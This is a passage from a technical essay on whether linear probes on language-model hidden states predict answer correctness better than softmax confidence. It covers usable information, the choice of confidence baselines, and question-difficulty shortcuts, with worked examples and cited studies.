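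A linear probe on the final state is therefore a linear probe on log ratios of the output probabilities. In the example, a probe with weights (−1, 2) computes twice the second log ratio minus the first. If such a probe beats softmax confidence, its extra signal was already in the model's full output, and the comparison shows only that softmax confidence is a poor summary of that output. The logit margin that performed so well for Villuri and colleagues is a single log ratio, between YES and NO.

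### Beyond the scalar, the output and the text

"The hidden state has information beyond the confidence" can turn into three different claims, depending on what we assume the reader already has.

| Claim | What the reader already has | Can the final hidden state add anything, in Shannon's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond this scalar | One confidence score | Almost always |
| Beyond the full output | Every next-token probability at that position | No, if the probabilities determine the state |
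| Beyond the text | The whole prompt | No |

A probe that beats one confidence score on AUROC is, at most, evidence for the claim in the top row. The bottom row follows from the data-processing inequality, because the model computes its hidden states from the prompt and its fixed weights. If the model always picks its most probable token and the grader is consistent, the prompt determines the correctness label. A reader with unlimited computing power could then work out the model's answer and whether it is right, so the hidden state would add no information.

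The algebra linking the state to the output applies only to the final normalised state at the position where the model chooses the token. A probe that reads the vector just before normalisation can also use the vector's length, which normalisation largely removes. After a middle layer, later layers combine the state with states at earlier positions, so a single middle-layer vector does not by itself determine the confidence in any simple way, and we can't recover the vector from the logits. A state read partway through the question cannot reflect the words that come after it.

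Multi-token answers complicate the comparison because the model computes a new final-layer hidden state before each token. The mean log-probability of a ten-token answer depends on ten of these states, while a probe may read only one.

If the model samples its answer, the confidence can contain information that the hidden state just before the answer lacks. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4, the right answer is A, and we sample 100 answers. That hidden state is the same every time, so a probe on it gives all 100 answers the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5. But the probability of the sampled letter is 0.6 for every right answer and 0.4 for every wrong one, so the confidence has an AUROC of 1. The random draw happens outside the network, so no state computed before it can contain the result. A probe that reads the state after the letter does not have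 this problem.

### Do different prompts give different states?

The inequality limits how much information the state can hold, but the state could hold much less if the model discards information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that decoder language models are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token. This holds even though normalisation and other steps inside the network can map different vectors to the same result.

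Nikolaou and colleagues treat the weights as variables in their proof. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between the final states is a smooth, real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on a page has no area. They construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of producing a collision, where both prompts have the same final state. Gradient descent with ordinary step sizes can't map a region with volume into a set with none, so the probability remains zero after any finite number of training steps.

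They also searched for collisions directly among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then recovered prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small one token at a time, running the model on guesses and keeping the token whose state matched. This reconstructed all 100 test prompts perfectly, in an average of 28 seconds each. The method needs the states at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

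The theorem assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions at full precision or when the hidden states were rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together as the context grew longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, not the hidden states, so the two results are compatible.

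Taken literally, injectivity makes Shannon information useless for judging what a model has computed. The theorem covers untrained networks with random weights. The last state of such a network determines the prompt, and the prompt determines whether, say, GPT-4 Turbo's most probable answer is right. A random network's state therefore has complete information about the errors of an unrelated model. By the same argument, the middle layers hold no information that the final state lacks, since a final state that determines the prompt also determines every other state the model computed from it.

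Nikolaou and colleagues infer that the information is present even when a probe fails. By the same reasoning, a probe's success can't establish that the information is there. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says of prompt recovery, there is a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that difficulty into the definition of information. They begin by choosing a class of predictors, 𝒱, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability f[x](y) for each possible label y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the class can reach:

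$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without any input, written ∅:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The class 𝒱 must include functions that ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information.

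With a restricted class of predictors, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computation, the encrypted and plain versions hold the same information about the message's topic. But an ordinary text classifier can get almost nothing from the encrypted version and a lot from the plain one, so decryption creates usable information. A language model may do something similar when it turns a prompt into hidden states from which a simple probe can predict correctness.

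The state is also no longer guaranteed to hold at least as much information as the confidence. Suppose a model answers 400 questions with options A and B, and the only relevant number in its hidden state is m, the logit of A minus the logit of B. It answers A if m is positive and B if m is negative.

| m | Answers | Correct | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 0.73 |
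| −1 | 100 | 60 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 100 | 90 | 0.95 |

The confidence depends only on the absolute value of m. It has an AUROC of 0.70 and provides 0.09 bits of usable information to a logistic regression. A logistic regression on m itself gets no usable information, even though m determines the confidence exactly. Its score must either always rise or always fall as m increases, but accuracy is high at both extremes of m, so the best it can do is give every answer the same score, which results in an AUROC of 0.50.

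Once we fix the class of predictors, comparing a probe with softmax confidence is a real experiment, because either the probe or softmax confidence can predict correctness better. The result shows whether the model's evidence about correctness is in a form that this class can use, which Shannon information does not measure.

But the conclusion can change with the class of predictors we allow. In the earlier example of 300 answers, accuracy was 60% at high confidence, 90% at middle confidence and 50% at low confidence. If we code the levels as 3, 2 and 1, a logistic regression can extract only about 0.005 bits from them. A predictor that can assign any accuracy to any level extracts 0.105 bits. A probe that provided 0.05 bits would therefore beat confidence if we allowed only logistic regression, but not if we allowed the more flexible predictor.

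Enlarging the class never reduces the usable information about a 0/1 label, provided the class already includes every constant prediction, but it does make the estimate less reliable. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks as the number of labelled examples increases. A claim about usable information should therefore specify the class, including what kind of probe was applied to the hidden state and how the predictors could use the confidence. Villuri and colleagues, for example, define what a model knows as what a linear observer can predict from its states. However, they measure it by AUROC, which is related to the reduction in log loss but is a different quantity.

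The three claims about "beyond" are now open questions. A final-layer probe can't go beyond the full output if both readers are linear and the output's reader gets the log ratios, because the two inputs are then interchangeable. It may if the output's reader gets the raw probabilities, or only the top five. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also defines conditional usable information, which is the usable information in one variable beyond another. Hewitt and colleagues use this measure for their conditional probing.

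When a probe is compared with a predictor that reads only the text, the result depends heavily on how good that predictor is. Hidden states will easily beat a count of words, but may not beat a large classifier trained on the same prompts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. In one experiment, small networks learned to pool the results of several studies. A probe for the studies' total precision explained 64% of the variance on familiar data but only 40% when sampling error dominated. The ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%, while the floor rose from 1% to 9%. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the hidden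 states had become worse.

Garg also computed a text-only floor for four well-known probing studies of language models, on geography, the board game Othello, truth and user demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Applying the method to correctness would require care, because with unlimited predictors the ceiling is perfect prediction whenever the model picks its top token. A useful ceiling, too, has to come from a stated class of predictors.

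### The dispute over bigger probes

Researchers who probed language models for grammar had much of this argument in 2020. Many preferred simple probes because a complex one might learn the task by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed checking for this with control tasks, which give every word a random label. A good probe should predict real parts of speech well and random labels badly.

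Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. If probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information, then every probe gives a lower limit:

$$I(Y; h) \ge H(Y) - \text{the probe's expected log loss}$$

The probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest limit, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex. On this view, finding a property in the hidden states is the same as learning to predict it from them, so it would not matter if an arithmetic probe did the sums itself.

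They proved that if no two sentences share a representation, the representations in BERT, an older language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. We would therefore learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. They considered the assumption mild, and the later injectivity theorem supports the same idea for decoders, though BERT is not a decoder.

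They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. Under their assumption, BERT holds at least as much Shannon information about parts of speech as fastText does, but their estimate of BERT's gain was positive in only five of eleven languages and fell to −0.13 bits in Turkish. They attributed the negative values to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data, and called for a precise account of how easy information is to extract.

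Hewitt and colleagues instead concluded from the same theorem that the purpose of probing isn't to estimate mutual information. They point out that a code giving each sentence a unique whole number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation, but is far less useful. In their view, the class of predictors is a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, and researchers should choose it for reasons outside the information theory. They also describe an alternative by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, who count the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe. This measure penalises a probe that has to learn a lot, whereas usable information doesn't account for how many examples the learning takes.

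*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that two controls for probes, random labels and the altered representations favoured by Pimentel and colleagues, are equivalent as long as the control is randomised.

A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the framework in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* to measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. With very little data, predictions from BERT's large vectors were worse than predictions made without any representation, because the learner overfitted. With unlimited data, the measure converges to Shannon information if the learner's model class contains the true relationship, and to usable information if it does not.

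A claim that a hidden state carries information about correctness should state both the class of predictors and the number of labelled answers used to train them. A probe with thousands of weights may do worse than softmax confidence when trained on 200 labelled answers and better when trained on 20,000, even though the model is the same. Someone who only wants to filter out wrong answers can reasonably use whichever predictor works best on the available data. A claim about how the model represents its own errors needs a narrower class of predictors, because a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle work out the answer itself from the prompt encoded in the hidden state.

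## Which confidence score the probe is compared with

Premise 2 is that the score the probe is compared with represents the model's confidence. Researchers use at least eight different scores as measures of confidence, and the same probe can easily beat one and do worse than another. Beating one score therefore supports only the claim that this score lacks some information about correctness. The probe also usually has an advantage, because it is trained on correctness labels and the confidence score is not.

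### Eight scores called confidence

Suppose a model answers the prompt x with the tokens y₁ to y_T. Let p_t be the probability it assigned to y_t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | $\max_z P(z \mid x)$ | How strongly the model favours its first choice for the next token |
| Mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$ | The average token of the answer |
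| Minimum log-probability | $\min_t \log p_t$ | The least certain token |
| Answer-span log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in E} \log p_t$ | The average over the n tokens, E, that state the answer itself |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_z P(z \mid x)\log P(z \mid x)$ | How concentrated the next-token probabilities are |
| Logit margin | $L(a; x) - L(b; x)$ | The preference for candidate token a over candidate token b |
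| P(True) | $P(\text{True} \mid x, y, q)$ | The probability of "True" when a follow-up question q asks whether the answer y is true |
| Sample agreement | $k/K$ | The share of K freshly sampled answers that match the original |

For a one-token answer, the mean and minimum are the same. For longer answers, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the mean of the log p_t rather than their sum, which is the log probability of the whole answer. Every extra token lowers the sum, and harder programming problems need longer solutions, so the sum would partly measure solution length.

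They also introduced P(True). The prompt contains the question and the model's proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability the model gives to A. With a fixed prompt that contained six worked examples, the scores from their 52-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably but were badly calibrated. The model gave almost all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 0.5. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the score on short-answer tasks, so different prompts give different versions of P(True).

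Agreement among samples avoids a problem with token probabilities, which is that a model can be sure of a fact and unsure how to phrase it. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" compete for probability although both are right. A popular variant called semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Kadavath and colleagues had tried a simpler version, the entropy of the answers themselves, which they estimated from 200 samples per question:

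$$H(A \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_t\Big]$$

On a set of programming problems, this score predicted success less well as the models grew larger. The larger models solved harder problems, but they also wrote many different correct programs for the same problem, so high entropy no longer meant that the model was guessing.

### Two answers, two rankings

Suppose a model outputs "The capital of Turkey is Istanbul", which is wrong, and gives the six tokens (treating each word as one token) probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40. When asked for Connecticut's capital, it outputs "It's Hartford", which is right, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90. The table converts each log-probability into a probability.

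| Score | Istanbul (wrong) | Hartford (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Minimum over all tokens | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Answer token only | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The mean ranks the wrong answer higher because that answer's five predictable words raise the average despite the one uncertain word. The minimum ranks the right answer higher, but it is still too low for Hartford, because the model was least certain there about beginning with "It's". If these two answers were the whole test set, the mean would have an AUROC of 0 and the minimum an AUROC of 1. On a larger set of such answers, a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 might beat one score and lose to the other, even though the hidden states are the same in both comparisons.

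### The same probe against different scores

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, are one of the main sources of the claim that hidden states contain more than the output. They had four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in free text, and trained probes on the hidden states. They found that the signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, so they computed each confidence score over those tokens too. These are some of the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

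| Score | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all tokens | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Minimum, all tokens | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Minimum, answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

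On TriviaQA, Mistral's better probe beats the mean confidence over all tokens by 0.25 and the minimum over the answer tokens by 0.10. For Llama 3, the lead shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04. The probe at the last token of Mistral's replies beats the mean by 0.11 but does worse than the minimum over the answer tokens by 0.04. A researcher who looked only at last-token probes could therefore report a clear win or a loss for the same model and questions, depending on which confidence score they used.

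Winobias is an exception. It asks which of two professions a pronoun refers to, in sentences that sometimes contradict gender stereotypes. No score in the table gets above 0.59 for Mistral, while the probe reaches 0.92, so picking a different one would not close the gap. But models tend to fail on the sentences that go against the stereotype. A probe might therefore be learning whether the chosen profession fits the stereotype, which would be a problem for premise 3 rather than premise 2.

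Orgad and colleagues also had their probe choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Its choices were more accurate than greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, by as much as 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no consistent preference for the right answer. This is their main evidence that a model can encode the right answer and still produce a wrong one. The other baselines were a random choice and a majority vote. None of the three baselines ranks the 30 answers by the probability of their answer tokens, which was the strongest confidence score in their own comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate that score's choices would have been.

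They also found that a probe could use the hidden states of a single answer to detect questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers in 30 attempts, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. Some of a probe's advantage over token probabilities may therefore come from predicting how much the model's sampled answers would disagree. Anyone can measure that disagreement without hidden states by asking the model the same question repeatedly.

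*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared a probe with P(True) and with semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers. On TriviaQA, across four models, semantic entropy reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, and P(True) between 0.74 and 0.83. The probe, which read the model's activations while the model judged its own answer, reached 0.87 to 0.90. Its lead over the better of the other two scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.11. So sample disagreement, at least as semantic entropy measures it, does not account for the probe's whole advantage.

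Their multiple-choice results show how much one score's strength can vary between models. They compared the top softmax probability on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with a predictor that combined this probability with features of the hidden states.

| Model | Softmax confidence | With hidden-state features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.179 |
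| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.026 |

The predictors that use hidden states all score between 0.77 and 0.83. The gap varies so much because softmax confidence is far worse on Qwen3-8B than on the other models. Testing the logit margin or the entropy could help explain why. Until the cause is known, the large gap on Qwen3-8B isn't good evidence that its hidden states are unusually informative about correctness.

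*A Heckler in the Hidden State* found even smaller differences in models that write code. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in and revise it over several steps instead of writing one token after another. A program counts as correct if it passes its tests, and the AUROC compares only attempts at the same problem. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 0.842. That is 0.004 above one confidence score, negative token entropy (0.838), and 0.044 above another, the average log-probability of the program's tokens when the model sees the whole program masked (0.798). For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677, below the log-probability of the program (0.703).

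The paper concludes that the probe has no consistent advantage over confidence. The samples are too small for a stronger conclusion, since the DiffuCoder comparison uses 95 attempts at 19 problems, and the paper says an error in the resampling makes its confidence intervals unreliable. But reporting only the best layer favoured the probe, so a lead of 0.004 is no evidence of added information.

### Labels for one side only

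A probe has thousands of weights to fit to the correctness labels, whereas training a single confidence score on those labels can at most reverse its ranking. The probe may therefore get a higher AUROC because it has learned something about the dataset, such as which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. A classifier trained on the same labels with access only to the model's outputs might have learned the same thing.

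Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Cognitive Dissonance*, one of the early studies of the claim. They compared the accuracy, not the AUROC, of two ways of getting answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The first was to query the model and take the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. The second was to train a linear probe on the final hidden state to classify question–answer pairs as right or wrong. The probe was more accurate on all three datasets with both models, but for GPT-J the margin ranged from 0.7 points on yes-or-no search questions (BoolQ) to 20.6 on true-or-false factual claims (CREAK).

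They noted that this might be unsurprising, because the probe had many training examples and the query had none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the original model's probe on science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK. The probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this comparison probably favors the outputs too much, but it shows that much of the probe's advantage on science questions and CREAK could have come from having training data.

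On CREAK, querying GPT-J gave the right answer 50.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the probe. But if about half the claims are true, a model that nearly always prefers the word "true" would score about 50%, however well its probabilities rank true claims above false ones. Accuracy can't distinguish that model from one whose probabilities are unrelated to whether the claims are true. Liu and colleagues thought it likely that better prompts would change the results, especially on CREAK.

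They also found that combining the model's outputs with the probe could improve on the probe alone. On the science questions, querying GPT-J was 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. This suggests that the probe had not extracted everything in the outputs. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare outside CREAK, and in most disagreements at least one of the two had low confidence.

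Training on labels from the test dataset can make a large difference to AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on top of their 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, adjusting the model's own weights as well. The classifier's AUROC on a passage-completion task was 0.606 when they trained it only on trivia, and 0.853 when they added training data from that task and two others. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar with ordinary probes. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another usually scored above chance, but it rarely beat the minimum score over the answer tokens, which needs no training, even though they counted a reversed ranking as a success for the probe. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

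A fairer rival would be a classifier that uses several output scores and trains on the same labels and folds as the probe:

$$\sigma(a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \dots + a_k s_k + b)$$

The scores s₁ to s_k might be the mean and minimum log-probability, the entropy, the logit margin and P(True). A regression on several scores can change the ranking a lot, unlike a logistic regression on one score. In the example with Istanbul and Hartford, it could give no weight to the mean over all tokens and rely on the answer token. If the probe still has a higher AUROC, the gap can't be explained by its training on correctness labels alone.

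Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, ran an experiment close to this one. They trained random forests on the same labels with two sets of inputs. The first was the hidden state at the first token of the answer, from whichever layer did best. The second came from the logit lens, which applies the model's final linear step to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if each layer were the last. From the resulting probabilities they computed the entropy, the rank and probability of the token the model eventually wrote, and whether that token was among the likely ones. The classifier trained on these scores had a higher AUROC than the one trained on hidden states in 11 of 12 comparisons, covering six models and two datasets. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROCs were 0.790 and 0.647.

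This is weaker evidence against the probe than it looks. The hidden states had higher accuracy in 6 of the 12 comparisons. The scores came from all layers and the hidden state from only one, so this time the hidden states were at a disadvantage. Random forests also split on one number at a time, which suits a few meaningful scores better than a signal spread over thousands of entries. The logit lens needs the hidden states of the earlier layers, so it is not an output-only method. The final layer's entropy and token probability were the most important single features, but a classifier that used only the final layer did worse than one that used only the earlier layers. Both classifiers had the same labels and types of score, so this difference gives some support to the original claim.

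### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues come closer to isolating what a probe adds to a well-chosen output score. They built the arguments for their yes/no task from 30 logical structures, each filled in with 20 topics, and made the false conclusions by editing the true ones in one place, for example by swapping two things. They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. The yes/no format also removes the visible differences between answers that could explain a probe's success in their separate experiment with written-out conclusions.

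They used three sizes of the model Qwen3. Accuracy here means choosing whichever of YES and NO has the higher logit.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gap | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

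The smallest model answers YES to everything, so its logit margin m in favour of YES is positive for every conclusion, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But m is usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, so it ranks them well even though the model's threshold of zero is too low to separate them.

The fix is to answer YES only if m is greater than a constant τ. Villuri and colleagues repeatedly fitted τ on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one. The fitted value was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. With this threshold, YES needs at least 95% of the combined probability of the two words. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid. Changing τ leaves the margin's AUROC at 0.887.

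Two other results support this explanation. When Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, accuracy rose to 81.9% and the average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, but the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after, on the same conclusions). Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy was lower where the offset was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

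For the 0.6B model, ordinary softmax confidence would have had the same AUROC as the margin, 0.887. The model always answers YES, so its answer is correct exactly when the conclusion is valid. Its confidence in YES, computed over only YES and NO, is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which increases with the margin m and so ranks the examples in the same order. The probe's 0.964 is far above the 0.50 for the model's answers but only modestly above the 0.887 for its probabilities.

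The larger models answer NO when m is negative, so their confidence in the answer they gave depends on the size of m, not its sign. The figures of 0.980 and 0.989 measure how well the margin and the probe separate valid conclusions from invalid ones, not how well they separate the model's correct answers from its mistakes. Because the models make so few mistakes, a score could do very well at the first task and poorly at the second.

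Villuri and colleagues report that the 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong when it answered freely, and that the probe was right on 63.4% of those, or 52. However, the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which means it made 60 errors. Thirty of these were among the 82 conclusions the model got wrong, so the other 30 were on conclusions that the model had judged correctly.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that remains at 0.6B. The margin is itself a linear probe on the final hidden state, with weights fixed by the model's output matrix. At 0.6B it achieves about 75% of the trained probe's separation between valid and invalid conclusions, and at 4B the two are equal. But the trained probe was fitted to labels from 29 structures, with a choice of layers, while the margin used no labels and only the final layer. The gap of 0.076 is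 therefore between a trained predictor and a single untrained score, and a classifier trained on several output scores might close some of it.

When the prompt asked for the arbitrary letters A and B instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse, so even this single number needed labels to set its direction. A logistic regression on the margin would have learned a negative weight and scored about 0.97. Comparing the probe with the raw margin would have given the probe a lead of more than 0.9, which one bit of supervision (whether to reverse the ranking) could remove.

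The gap between the probe and the margin was wider than in any of the logic results when Villuri and colleagues described two or three moves on a grid and asked the 0.6B model whether they led to a given position. The margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. So the probe's advantage was largest on a task that the model could only partly do. Villuri and colleagues recommend that researchers who claim hidden knowledge compare their probes with the logit margin and with outputs corrected for the model's bias towards one answer.

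### When a cheap score is the right rival

The source of a probe's advantage may not matter if the aim is to catch wrong answers in a working product. A developer who currently uses the top softmax probability can learn from the direct comparison whether a probe would do better. Dakhmouche and colleagues chose the top softmax probability as their baseline on multiple-choice questions because they regard it as the best existing method there. If a predictor with hidden-state features scores 0.83 on Qwen3-8B and softmax confidence scores 0.65, the developer has a good reason to use the predictor, whether the improvement comes from the hidden states or from the labels.

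This is right, but the developer can choose from more than one scalar. Token probabilities are computed along with the answer, P(True) takes one extra query, and sample agreement takes many. A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs access to the hidden states and labelled answers, and the transfer results of Orgad and colleagues suggest that it may need new labels for each kind of task. A developer with those labels could also train a classifier on the output scores, which would work without the hidden states. The raw scalar is the right comparison only if the developer would otherwise use it unchanged.

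For Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, with labels for 29 structures, the one-parameter correction classifies 81.0% of the conclusions correctly and the probe 89.8%. A developer with full access to the model would probably use the probe for the extra nine points, but one who can see only log-probabilities could still raise accuracy from 50% to 81% by moving the threshold.

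## Question difficulty and what other models can predict

Some questions are harder than others, so a probe can predict correctness from the question's difficulty without detecting anything about the answer. If a probe does this, premise 3 fails, because its extra signal is not about whether this particular answer is right. In most of the experiments below, difficulty explains much of the probe's success, and other models usually predict a model's errors about as well as the model itself does. Some experiments also find a smaller signal that is specific to the answer or to the model.

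### A probe that reads only the topic

The model in the earlier example gives all its history and chemistry answers a confidence of 0.9. Suppose it answers 100 questions on each subject and gets 90 right in history and 50 in chemistry. A probe that detects only the topic gives every history answer one high score and every chemistry answer one low score. Pairing each of the 140 correct answers with each of the 60 wrong ones gives 8,400 pairs.

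| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Points for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Chemistry | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| History | History | 900 | 450 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Chemistry | History | 500 | 0 |

The probe gets 6,200 points, for an AUROC of 0.74. Softmax confidence ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.50. But the probe also ties on every pair within history or within chemistry, so it cannot tell a right history answer from a wrong one.

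Detecting the topic counts as added information, which is enough for the weak reading. It is also useful, since someone with time to check only half the answers should check the ones on chemistry. But it isn't evidence for the strong reading, because the probe would do just as well if the question's subject were the only information about the model's errors in the hidden states.

More generally, an AUROC is an average over two kinds of pair:

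$$\text{AUROC} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here w is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, w is 0.40, and the AUROC is 0.50 within topics and 0.90 between topics. If each question is its own group and the model answers each question once, w is zero. The AUROC then depends entirely on comparisons between different questions, so all of a probe's AUROC can come from sorting questions from easy to hard.

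### Shortcuts in the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, divide the information in a hidden state into two kinds. Question-side information, such as the subject or format, is the same for any model that reads the question. Model-side information, such as whether the model has learned the fact it needs, is specific to one model. They argue that only the use of model-side information should count as self-awareness.

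They found several shortcuts in popular sets of factual questions. One is the domain of the question. In some ParaRel domains, Llama 3 8B's success rate is close to 0 or 1, so a probe can predict correctness there well just by recognising the domain. Another is the format, because a guess is right half the time on a two-way choice and almost never on an open question. A third is an incomplete answer key. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to this type of question tend to be marked wrong.

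The labels in the SelfAware dataset depend only on the question. For example, "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable whichever model is answering. A probe could therefore score perfectly on SelfAware by using the meaning of the questions, without any information about the model.

To measure the problem, Seo and colleagues estimate the score that a predictor could reach from question-side information alone, and subtract it from the predictor's full score:

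$$\text{model-side effect} \approx \mathcal{A}(s_Q, s_M) - \mathcal{A}(s_Q)$$

where 𝒜 is a measure such as AUROC and s_Q and s_M are the two kinds of information. For the topic probe the result is 0.74 − 0.74 = 0. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on shortcuts, and that methods which do so generalise badly to new kinds of question.

The subtraction can also remove too much. Suppose the model gets chemistry questions wrong because it lacks the facts, and its hidden states encode that a fact is missing. The topic and this signal then predict mostly the same errors, and the subtraction removes all of that overlap as information about the question. A small remainder therefore doesn't show that the signal from the hidden states is weak.

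To capture model-side information, they propose having the model answer in one word and using its confidence in that answer. This method did particularly well on datasets with weak shortcuts, though it does not suit long answers. So some of hidden states' advantage over confidence on ordinary benchmarks may come from information about the question.

### How far question features go

The simplest control is to train a baseline on features of the question. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used prompt length. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the program Qwen3-4B was about to write would pass its tests. The model solved 40.1% of the 444 programming problems at the first attempt. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

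Di Cicco then removed the effect of prompt length from the hidden states. He fitted a straight line to predict each of the state's 2,560 numbers from the prompt's length, and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what was left still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

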